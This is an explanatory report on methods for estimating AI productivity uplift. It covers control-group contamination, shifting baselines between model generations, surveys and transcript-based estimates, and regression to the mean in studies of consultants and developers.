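Paskov and colleagues call it contamination when control group members get hold of AI tools the rules forbid. One of their interviewees expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people who aren't given the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. In an AI study, a participant with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 40 with it. If 30% of the control group secretly use AI, the measured saving will be 14 minutes instead of 20. Dividing by 0.7 corrects for this, as it does for pupils who switch classes, but only if the control group members who used AI gained as much from it as the treatment group did. Their gains could differ if they used a weaker free model, or turned to AI only when they were stuck.

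A control group can use AI without breaking the trial's rules, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. If these answers save everyone in an internet-only group 8 minutes, that group takes 52 minutes instead of 60, and the trial finds a saving of 12 minutes instead of 20. The 12-minute figure correctly measures what a chatbot adds to the internet as it exists today, but it understates what AI as a whole adds. "Internet-only" therefore meant different control conditions in 2023 and 2026 trials.

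In some trials the control group may use whatever it likes. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes one that began in March 2026. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them Claude Code, free for two months. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. These are the shares of each group that used AI for three parts of their research:

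| | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Both groups in the trial used AI, and their rates of use differed by only 7 to 11 percentage points. The 14% is the effect of offering people one more tool for a while, which is useful to a university deciding whether to buy licences. It is a poor measure of what AI does for social science. The lack of extra papers is equally poor evidence that AI does nothing, especially since many papers take longer than six months. The control group was also changing during the trial. Among all the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October.

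### Spillovers and compensation

AI can affect people in the control group who never use it. A programmer with an AI assistant may discover a good way to organise a test and mention it at lunch to a colleague without one. Paskov and colleagues call this a spillover, and consider it most likely in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people share what they learn. Shared tips make the measured uplift too small. Dividing that uplift by the difference in AI use between the two groups doesn't correct this, because the colleague can truthfully report never having used AI.

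People also make up for what they lack. Parents may hire a tutor when their child gets a weak teacher, and Koedel and colleagues note that value-added scores include such adjustments because researchers can't observe them. A tutor who makes up for half of the lost learning halves the apparent difference between the weak teacher and an average one. Members of a control group may likewise ask an expert friend, or work through the evening to prove that they can do without AI. These responses belong in the comparison only if people would do the same outside a trial.

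### Keeping the groups apart

The practitioners suggested that researchers lend participants restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network, recruit people who don't know each other, or schedule the two groups at different times. They also suggested monitoring what the control group does online and removing people who break the rules, or offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Several practitioners thought that rewarding compliance works better than trying to detect cheating.

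Excluding control participants who admit to using AI can bias the result. Suppose half of a control group of 100 need 40 minutes for a task and the other half need 80, an average of 60. Twenty of the slower people give up and use AI. If the researchers exclude them, the remaining 80 people average 55 minutes, so AI appears to save 5 minutes less than it does. An intention-to-treat analysis would keep them in, and the researchers could then use the admissions to estimate how much AI use differed between the groups.

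Separating people who work together is harder. A company can randomise whole teams so that tips stay within a team, but this makes the estimate less precise. If 110 people work in 11 teams of ten, and a tenth of the variation in their results lies between teams, the trial is about as informative as one that randomises 58 people individually.

All these measures make the study less realistic. An internet without AI hardly exists outside a laboratory, and Paskov and colleagues note that the long, natural studies that best represent real use are also the most exposed to leaks. They rate contamination and spillovers as familiar problems whose standard remedies are inadequate for studies of AI. Often the best a researcher can do is measure what the control group used and publish it with the result. The practitioners also want standard sets of tools for common settings, such as academic research,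 so that "no AI" means the same thing in different trials.

### A baseline that rises with each model

If every new model is compared with the one before, large changes can go unnoticed. Suppose a task takes 60 hours without AI, and each of five successive models makes people 1.3 times as fast as the last:

| Model | Hours | Speed-up over the previous condition | Speed-up over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
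| First | 46 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 36 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 27 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 21 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 16 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

A company that has promised extra safeguards for any model with an uplift of at least 1.5 would never apply them if it used the previous model as the control. With a no-AI control, it would apply them from the second model on. The steps look even smaller in hours, since the first model saves 14 hours and the fifth saves 5 more than the fourth. One of the practitioners called this the "boiling frog" problem.

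Noise makes the problem worse, because small trials can fail to detect any of the steps. Hua found that developers who switched to a newer Claude model merged 2.4% more changes per week than developers who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Six successive gains of 2.4% would compound to 15%, while six successive changes at the ends of the interval would compound to a fall of 26% or a rise of 79%. A series of results that are each "not significant" is therefore weak evidence that little has changed overall.

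A serious argument for the moving comparison is that if an attacker can already use last month's model, a new release adds only the difference between the two, and delaying it prevents only that much harm. However, this assumes that last month's model will stay available. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The strongest downloadable model is therefore a better control for deciding whether to delay a release than the company's own previous model. The moving comparison also means that if every developer counts only the small increase from its own release, nobody has to justify the total increase.

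A fixed historical control shows the total effect of AI, but it is hard to maintain. Researchers could save the results of an old no-AI group and compare later participants' results with those. But participants would not be randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups might differ in skill. A newer model may also have seen the tasks in its training data. Unaided work also becomes a less realistic alternative as people forget how to work without AI or stop doing those tasks altogether.

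An older model can serve as the fixed control instead, and people may object less to using it than to working with nothing. If METR keeps using Opus 4.6 as the comparison for Fable 5's successors, on the same task with new random assignment each time, it can compare the results without multiplying anything. This requires Anthropic to keep the old model available and unchanged. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could solve this by guaranteeing researchers access to frozen versions, which need not be public. A trial could then give one group the frozen model and another the best tools people currently have, and report the new model's uplift against both.

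## Surveys, work transcripts and output-based calculations

When too few people are willing to work without AI to form a comparison group, researchers can try to estimate what AI users would have done without it. In a survey, workers make this estimate from memory. In a transcript study, a language model reads records of the work and estimates how long it would have taken by hand. An output-based calculation takes the increase in something a company can count, such as lines of code, and converts it into uplift with an economic formula. All three methods are cheaper than a large trial, but none measures Y(0), the result without AI.

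### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People change what they do once AI makes some tasks cheap, so the size of the uplift depends on which tasks we time. METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, separates three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI.
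- Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it, if they choose their tasks freely in both cases.

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and needs an hour to write either a document or a pull request. AI halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't change the time needed for a document. The engineer spends four hours a day on each, both before and after getting AI.

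| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 1.50 |

To calculate uplift in value, we need to know how much the engineer's work is worth. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each document is worth more when there are more pull requests, and vice versa. When that product rises from 16 to 32, value rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift factor of 1.41.

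The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has sped up. The new-task figure is too high because it assumes an engineer without AI would spend 12 hours on four documents and eight pull requests, when writing 5.66 of each would produce the same value in 11.3 hours. Dividing 11.3 by 8 gives 1.41 again.

The gap widens as the speedup from AI varies more between tasks. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three measures are 1.67 for old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for new tasks. Economists use the same inequalities for the cost of living, since shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper. The ranking depends on people choosing tasks to produce as much value as they can and knowing how much AI speeds up each one. It can fail if they use AI because they enjoy it, or wrongly think it is saving them time.

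Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. The worst case is what METR calls a Cadillac task, one that people do only because AI has made it so much faster. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one on the first attempt. Work that would have taken months took minutes, but he had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that he didn't value it much.

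### METR's survey of technical workers

For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers to these three questions implied that AI had multiplied the value of people's work by between 1.4 and 2. When METR asked about speed, the median multiplier was 3.

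Cadillac tasks probably explain part of the difference. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours a week on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and four hours on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so her speed-up is 3.9. If the website is worth as much to her as five hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours' worth of that work to 41, or 2.5%. METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

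The three value questions also served as a check on one another. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value in one month. The answers were moderately correlated, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between these two questions. METR also looked for impossible or contradictory answers, such as working hours that added up to 150% or more, and excluded ten people who gave many of them.

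These checks can catch careless answers, but a person who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their output can still give consistent answers of "two months", "two copies" and "half". The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI at work for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain because a language model had estimated the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and employers receive most of the benefit when their staff get more done. Seven people put their uplift at ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could find public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

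METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suggests four possible reasons:

- They know about the gap between belief and measurement in its first trial, and correct for it.
- They know about the gap and correct too much.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They are less free to switch to the tasks where AI adds the most value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, most other people's answers are too high, whereas if the second is right, METR's are too low. More survey answers won't settle which is right, since both explanations predict the same low numbers.

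The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would allow it to compare their later reports with their forecasts but not to check whether either is accurate.

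Some AI companies use surveys to judge whether AI is accelerating their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, 130 of the company's research staff answered a poll in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question concerned projects they would have worked on regardless, so it should have excluded most Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their new tasks anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

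METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing and granularity of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR now recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people who do the work.

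### Seven people's transcripts

Coding agents keep a record of each session, and this record at least doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In February 2026, Amy Deng at METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced the month before. For each person and day, Deng calculated

$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{time spent with AI}}$$

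The time spent with AI came from counting the 10-minute windows in which the person typed something. For the time without AI, GPT-4o first summarised what the agent had done, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. Failed and abandoned requests counted as zero, and so did time spent setting up agents.

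The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. To check GPT-5's estimates of time without AI, Deng compared 34 of them with estimates by METR staff. On average, the two were within a factor of two or three of each other, and their correlation on a log scale was 0.83. This correlation doesn't rule out consistent overestimation, because doubling every GPT-5 estimate would double the time savings without changing the correlation. GPT-5's estimates were higher than the staff's in most of the 34 cases. The staff were also guessing, since nobody had done these tasks by hand.

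Deng separately asked several of the staff how much Claude Code had sped up their day's work. Every answer was below the estimate from that person's transcripts. Self-reports probably overstate the speedup, so this suggests that the transcript estimates overstate it even more.

Cadillac tasks, which a person wouldn't have done without AI, also inflate the result. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about three and a half were Cadillac tasks, and they made up 47% of the estimated time the sample would have taken without AI. Suppose someone with the same mix of tasks spends 20 hours on work that would have taken 100 hours without AI, a time savings factor of 5. If the 47 hours of extra work are worthless, the person has done 53 hours of useful work in 20 hours, and the uplift is 2.65. If those hours are worth half as much as the rest, the uplift is 3.8.

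The transcripts also leave out the time people spend working without Claude Code. Someone who codes for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings at a factor of 1 has a factor of (16 + 4)/8 = 2.5 for the whole day. Deng therefore calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on uplift. The bound is soft because people may also have gained from chatbots that the transcripts don't cover, though Deng thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the other errors for these seven people.

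The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged 1.1 to 1.5. Running several agents may really have made this person faster. It may also have led them to take on less valuable work, and seven people are too few to tell.

Researchers can use similar data to estimate effects on a whole economy. As METR describes it, a 2025 calculation by Tamkin and McCrory started with the kinds of work people regularly used Claude for, which make up about 11% of American work, weighted by wages. A language model's estimates implied that Claude sped up the tasks in its transcripts fivefold. A standard economic approximation gives a productivity gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high because the calculation applies the fivefold speed-up to all translation, for example, when people may ask Claude to translate a simple paragraph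 and still translate a difficult contract themselves.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had before coding agents. (*When AI builds itself* gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, but output per person was flat until 2025.) The company added that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In July, Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to calculate the true gain in a note called *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*.

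Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and writing up results:

$$Y = C^{\beta} \times O^{1-\beta}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of code, $O$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code increases by a factor of $M$ and other work stays the same, then output increases by

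$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. Eight times the code produces much less than eight times the output because researchers have no more ideas or results to go with it.

Kwa chose 0.5 because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that it is uncertain. The uplift depends heavily on this share. It would be 4.3 if researchers had spent 70% of their time coding and 1.9 if they had spent 30%. It is above 2 only if they spent more than a third of their time coding.

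The formula also assumes that code and other work can replace each other to a particular degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the simple model. It is lower if extra code is of little use without more of everything else, and higher if code can stand in for other work. Kwa solved a more general model for different values of σ, always requiring that code output rise eightfold:

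| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is of little use, researchers move their time to other work, so AI must have sped up coding a great deal for them still to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute for other work, they code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough. For values of σ near 1, the effect on the uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8 and explains the title.

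This makes the result robust to σ, but not to errors in β or in the eightfold figure. With β at 0.5, the uplift falls below 2 if the new code is worth less than half as much per line as the old. Kwa discusses three ways in which that could happen:

- AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI.
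- Much of the new code may be barely useful. METR's staff have had AI build a tool to visualise a project's tasks, for example, and redo a whole statistical analysis for one sanity check.
- Researchers may write code because it has become fun, not because it helps the research.

AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, he estimated an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Adding a correction of 1.83 for longer code lowered the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. His overall estimate was about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps with other work too. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is about 2.7-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

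Chen and Stratton's study of firms that adopted agents allows a rough test of the formula. At a β of 0.5, the formula predicts that the 30% rise in lines of code made output 14% more valuable, but the study ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. This suggests that the formula may overstate the gain when code has to wait for review, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck at the company too. The result doesn't refute the formula, because a somewhat lower β would bring the prediction under 12% and completed tasks are an imperfect measure of value.

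Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's research would not be progressing 2.83 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up is roughly the labour speed-up to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power of 0.45. If compute stays the same, a labour speed-up of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77. So a researcher uplift above 2 was compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

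### Checking one imperfect measure against another

Education researchers have long compared value-added scores with other measures of teaching. The Gates Foundation's study also used surveys in which pupils described their classes, and ratings of lessons by trained observers. An easy test may raise a teacher's value-added score without affecting the observer's rating, and a lenient observer can't raise the pupils' test scores. If a teacher does well on both, the result is less likely to be due to luck in one of them.

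But a teacher who always gets cooperative children may do well on all three measures. The children learn more than their earlier scores predict, the observer sees a calm classroom, and the pupils say they enjoy the lessons. The measures then agree partly because they all make the same error of crediting the teacher for the children's cooperativeness.

To see how misleading this can be, suppose that teachers' true effects have a variance of 1, and that two measures of them each have an independent error with a variance of 1. The correlation between the measures is 0.5, and averaging them halves the variance of the error to 0.5. Now add a further error, also with a variance of 1, that is the same in both measures:

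$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1 + 1}{1 + 1 + 1} = 0.67 \qquad \text{error variance of the average} = 1 + \frac{1}{2} = 1.5$$

The measures agree more than before, but their average is three times as noisy. Adding more measures with the same shared error could never bring the variance below 1.

The AI estimates share errors in this way. The median speed-up in METR's survey was 3, Kwa's simple formula gives 2.83, and both figures are within the range from the transcripts. But a dashboard that nobody needed raises all three estimates, because the person who made it remembers it as a huge time saving, GPT-5 counts the hours it would have taken by hand, and the dashboard's code adds to the company's total. The estimates also draw on one another. Kwa cites METR's survey as a reason to reject one of the ways the uplift could be below 2, and METR checked GPT-5's estimates against its staff's guesses.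 Anthropic's employees presumably know that they are merging far more code, which may influence their poll answers. According to Lorica, METR's assessment of research at Anthropic also used employee surveys, so it isn't a fully independent check on what the staff believe.

Measures with opposite biases are more useful together. Trials understate uplift when developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most, and transcripts overstate it when they include Cadillac tasks. If both methods covered the same people, the true uplift would probably lie between the two results. The existing estimates can't be paired this way because METR's second trial and Deng's transcripts cover different people doing different work, and the transcripts involve newer models.

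Education researchers could also check their measures against classes that principals had assigned by lottery. AI researchers have hardly begun to make such checks. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same outcome. Deng proposes testing transcript estimates against a randomised trial. If transcripts from the AI group implied a fourfold speed-up and the trial found a twofold one, analysts could reduce estimates for people outside the trial by a similar proportion.

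The discount would be valid only while people kept using AI for similar work. It would also depend on which tasks the trial used. In a trial like METR's fixed-task pilot, everyone does the same job, so nobody can switch to a Cadillac task. Such a trial would be a good test of whether a language model can estimate how long work takes without AI, but it wouldn't measure how much of the work people now do with AI is worth doing.

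## Regression to the mean

Studies of AI at work often report that the weakest performers gained the most. Chance can produce this pattern even if the AI has no effect, because people who score unusually badly on one occasion tend to do better on the next.

### Skill and luck

Suppose a test score $X$ is the sum of a stable part $T$, which reflects skill, and a chance part $E$, which reflects luck on the day. Luck averages zero and does not carry over to the next test. In this notation, the test's reliability, $R$, is a ratio of variances:

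$$X = T + E, \qquad R = \frac{V(T)}{V(X)}$$

Someone with a very low score is probably both less skilled than average and unlucky. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, and $m$ is the average score, the best prediction of a person's second score from the first is

$$m + R\,(X_1 - m)$$

If a test has a reliability of 0.5, people who score 20 points below average will, on average, score 10 below on a retest, a gain of 10 points without any treatment. People who score 20 above average will lose 10 on average. The scores stay as spread out as before because different people are lucky the second time.

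Now suppose that half of these people, chosen at random, use an AI system on the second test, and that it adds 4 points to each user's score.

| First score | Change without AI | Change with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 below average | +10 | +14 | 4 |
| 20 above average | −10 | −6 | 4 |

The control group regresses by the same amount as the AI group, so subtracting the control group's change from the AI group's recovers the true effect of 4 points in both rows. Without the control group, AI would appear to help weak performers enormously and harm strong ones.

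### Exceptional years and small classes

A teacher's value-added score partly reflects luck, so an exceptional year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. This can make useless policies look effective. If a district sends its lowest-scoring teachers on a course, most of them will probably score better the next year, even if the course taught them nothing. Similarly, the scores of teachers who win a prize for scoring highest will probably fall the next year, which can make them seem complacent.

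Luck affects a teacher's score most when the teacher has few pupils, which Koedel and colleagues describe as common. Suppose that half of teachers have 10 pupils and half have 40, that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the part of a pupil's score that the model can't predict has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 5.4% of the teachers with small classes will get a raw score above 0.35, compared with 2.0% of those with large classes. Teachers with small classes will therefore make up nearly three quarters of those scoring above 0.35, and the same share of those scoring below −0.35, though they are no better or worse on average.

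### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is to pull each score towards the average, and to pull harder when the score is noisier. Koedel and colleagues give the formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{shrunken score} = a_j\,\hat{\mu}_j + (1 - a_j)\,\bar{\mu}, \qquad a_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2/n_j}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the teacher's raw score, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average teacher's score, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of true teacher effects, $s^2$ is the variance of the unpredicted part of pupils' scores, and $n_j$ is the number of pupils. The weight $a_j$ is the reliability of the raw score.

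With the standard deviations above, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0225 and $s^2$ is 0.25. For a teacher with 25 pupils, the noise has a variance of 0.25/25 = 0.01, and the weight is 0.0225/0.0325 = 0.69. If the average score is zero, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.21. The result depends heavily on the number of pupils:

| Pupils | Weight on raw score | Raw score of 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
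| 25 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Shrinkage makes scores more accurate on average, but it pulls the scores of unusual teachers with few pupils too close to the mean. Teachers with 10 pupils and a raw score of 0.30 have an average true effect of 0.14, so 0.14 is the best single guess for each of them. But some of them are as good as their raw score suggests. A teacher whose true effect is 0.30 and who always has 10 pupils would get an average shrunken score of only 0.14. Very bad teachers with 10 pupils would, on average, get scores that are too high for the same reason.

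The gain in accuracy from shrinkage can be modest. For a class of 25, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 0.10 to 0.083. If every teacher had 25 pupils, it would not change their order. Koedel and colleagues cite two studies that found limited benefits, but note that researchers increasingly use shrunken scores. One reason is that noise in a raw score weakens its apparent link with other outcomes, such as pupils' later results, and shrinkage reduces this problem.

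### Does AI help the weakest most?

A trial can answer this question if researchers measure skill before they randomly assign access to AI. They can then compare low scorers who got AI with low scorers who did not, and do the same for high scorers. Regression to the mean affects both arms equally, so it cancels out.

The design that creates a false pattern sorts people by their own score without AI and then measures their gain from that same score. Bad luck puts people in the bottom group and also lowers the starting point for their gain. If AI has no effect and the two tests have equal variance, the correlation between starting score and gain is

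$$-\sqrt{\frac{1 - R}{2}}$$

With a reliability of 0.5, that is −0.5, which would look like strong evidence that AI narrows the gap between people.

Regression to the mean can distort the results of a crossover trial even if the order of the two conditions is randomised. If researchers plot each person's gain against their no-AI score, the lowest scorers would appear to gain most even if AI did nothing. Researchers should instead group people by their score on a separate task that isn't used to calculate the gain.

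Even in a sound design, a noisy measure of skill makes real differences in AI's effect look smaller. Suppose AI adds 6 points for people whose true skill is 10 points below average and 2 points for people 10 above. If researchers sort people by a test with a reliability of 0.5, those who scored 10 below would gain an average of 5 points, and those who scored 10 above would gain 3. To find the full 4-point difference, the researchers would have to compare people who scored 20 below and 20 above. The trial would also need to be large, because the difference in effect between two equal halves split by skill has twice the standard error of the overall effect.

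### The consultants study

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker performers most comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes an experiment that tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. About half of them (385) worked on product ideas. They first spent 30 minutes planning a new drink without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short training, and gave them 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about launching a new shoe.

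Human graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI. The control group averaged 4.10, the GPT-4 group 5.66 and the group with training 5.85. The groups were formed at random, so regression to the mean can't explain the differences between them.

The claim about weaker performers rests on a different comparison. The researchers split the consultants who had used AI into halves by their score on the drink task, then compared each half's score on the shoe task with its drink score. The bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%. This design produces regression to the mean because the drink score both determines who is in each half and serves as the baseline. The comparison leaves out the control group, which also did both tasks.

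How much could chance explain? In a regression covering all three groups, each extra point on the drink task went with only 0.16 extra points on the shoe task, among people with the same access to AI. One of the researchers, Mollick (2023), in *Everyone is above average*, adds that the gap between the halves fell from 22% to 4% when the consultants used GPT-4. Suppose the top half averaged 100 on the first task and the bottom half 78, so that the overall average was 89. If the tasks were equally hard and the slope of 0.16 applied to everyone, the halves would score about 91 and 87 on the second task without AI. Now let AI add the same 25 points for everyone:

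| | First task, no AI | Second task, no AI | Second task, with AI | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 78 | 87 | 112 | 44% |
| Top half | 100 | 91 | 116 | 16% |

An AI system that helps everyone equally would therefore produce almost exactly the published figures, and the gap between the halves would shrink to about 3%, close to Mollick's 4%.

This doesn't prove that the gains were equal, because the slope of 0.16 is an average over people with and without AI. If GPT-4 had completely erased the advantage of the better consultants, the slope among AI users would be zero, and the slope in the control group, about a third of the sample, would have to be about 0.48. In that case, AI would have helped the bottom half more. But even then, about half of the original gap would have closed without AI. (The slope has a standard error of 0.05, so these figures are rough.)

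Some real levelling is plausible, because many consultants submitted GPT-4's text almost unchanged, and if everyone hands in the same answer, earlier differences in skill can't matter. BCG's own account of the trial, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), reports that people who departed further from GPT-4's draft tended to get lower marks, and that the spread of performance shrank dramatically between the first task and the second.

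That shrinkage is weak evidence, because the first task had 5 questions and the second had 18. Averaging over more questions cancels out more luck, so the scores would probably have bunched together anyway. A fairer test is to compare people with and without AI on the same task. In the journal version of the study (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the standard deviation of the shoe scores was 0.45 in the control group, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. Those are 10%, 11% and 9% of the groups' respective averages, so AI did not noticeably narrow the spread.

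Graders can add to the problem. If a harsh grader marks someone's first task and an average one marks the second, the person will seem to improve. Because different people might have marked a consultant's two submissions, Candelon and colleagues compared score distributions between the two tasks using GPT-4's grades. This removes differences between graders, but not the luck in a consultant's own work. The slope was about the same with GPT-4's grades, at 0.17.

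The journal version used three graders per answer instead of two, and the overall improvement in quality fell from over 40% to 32%. Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by the Harvard institute where several of the researchers work, gives the gains as 31% for the bottom half and 11% for the top half. These figures are open to the same objection. The researchers could settle the matter by using data they already have to report how the bottom and top halves of the control group did on the second task.

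### Customer support and other studies

The other study usually cited is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues' summary, the less skilled agents became more productive, while the effect on the most skilled was negligible.

Agents who are still waiting for the assistant can serve as a comparison group, but using them doesn't automatically remove regression to the mean. An agent may rank low after a month of unusually difficult calls, and would then recover with or without AI. To cancel this out, analysts have to rank the waiting agents over the same period as the agents who have the assistant, and follow both groups for the same length of time.

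The study also found larger gains among newer agents, which is more convincing. Length of service doesn't depend on luck, so grouping agents by it doesn't create the false pattern. But new agents improve quickly as they learn the work, so they should be compared with equally new agents who don't have the assistant.

According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, a study of law exams found that the weakest students benefited enormously from AI while the strongest did worse. Regression to the mean produces this pattern by itself, so the strength of the result depends on the quality of the comparison group. Among small-business owners in Kenya, however, AI advice helped those who were already doing well, while those doing badly tended to fare worse. Regression to the mean can't explain this result because it would produce the opposite pattern.

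The AI systems in these studies are now out of date. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and the customer-support assistant was older still. METR's 2025 trial with software developers addressed a related question more recently and found that AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. METR randomised every task, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. However, the trial compared tasks by how well developers knew them, rather than comparing developers by ability.

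The most plausible reading is that AI narrows gaps when it can do most of a task by itself, because everyone can then submit roughly the same answer. When people have to judge whether the AI's advice is good, as the Kenyan business owners did, more capable people may gain more. A proper test would require a trial with current models, a good pre-test, and both kinds of task.

### Picking the best of many

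Regression to the mean also affects estimates that people select because they are high. Suppose a company tests ten AI models in a small trial each. Every model really saves 10% of working time, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, so that model will appear to save nearly 18%. When the company buys it and measures again, the estimated saving will probably fall to about 10%, and managers may blame the drop on poor training or fading novelty.

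The best-looking model is usually overrated even when some models really are better than others. If the true savings also have a standard deviation of 5 points around the average of 10%, the best-looking model will appear to save about 21%, but its true saving will average about 15%. That still makes it a good choice. The shrinkage formula corrects for the overestimate. Half the variance in the estimates is real, so the weight is 0.5, and the estimate of 21% shrinks halfway toward the average, to about 15%.

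Random assignment doesn't prevent this. Each of the ten trials gives an unbiased estimate, but choosing among them after seeing the results introduces bias. The same bias arises when researchers test many tasks in one trial and report the one on which AI helped most, or divide participants in many ways and report the group that gained most.

Choosing tasks for their expected results is a separate source of bias. The other 373 consultants in the BCG trial worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The share of correct answers was 84% in the control group, 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and training. This is good evidence that an AI system's mistakes can lead people to wrong answers. But the drop doesn't measure how much AI harms consultants' work in general, because the researchers looked for a task on which GPT-4 would fail.

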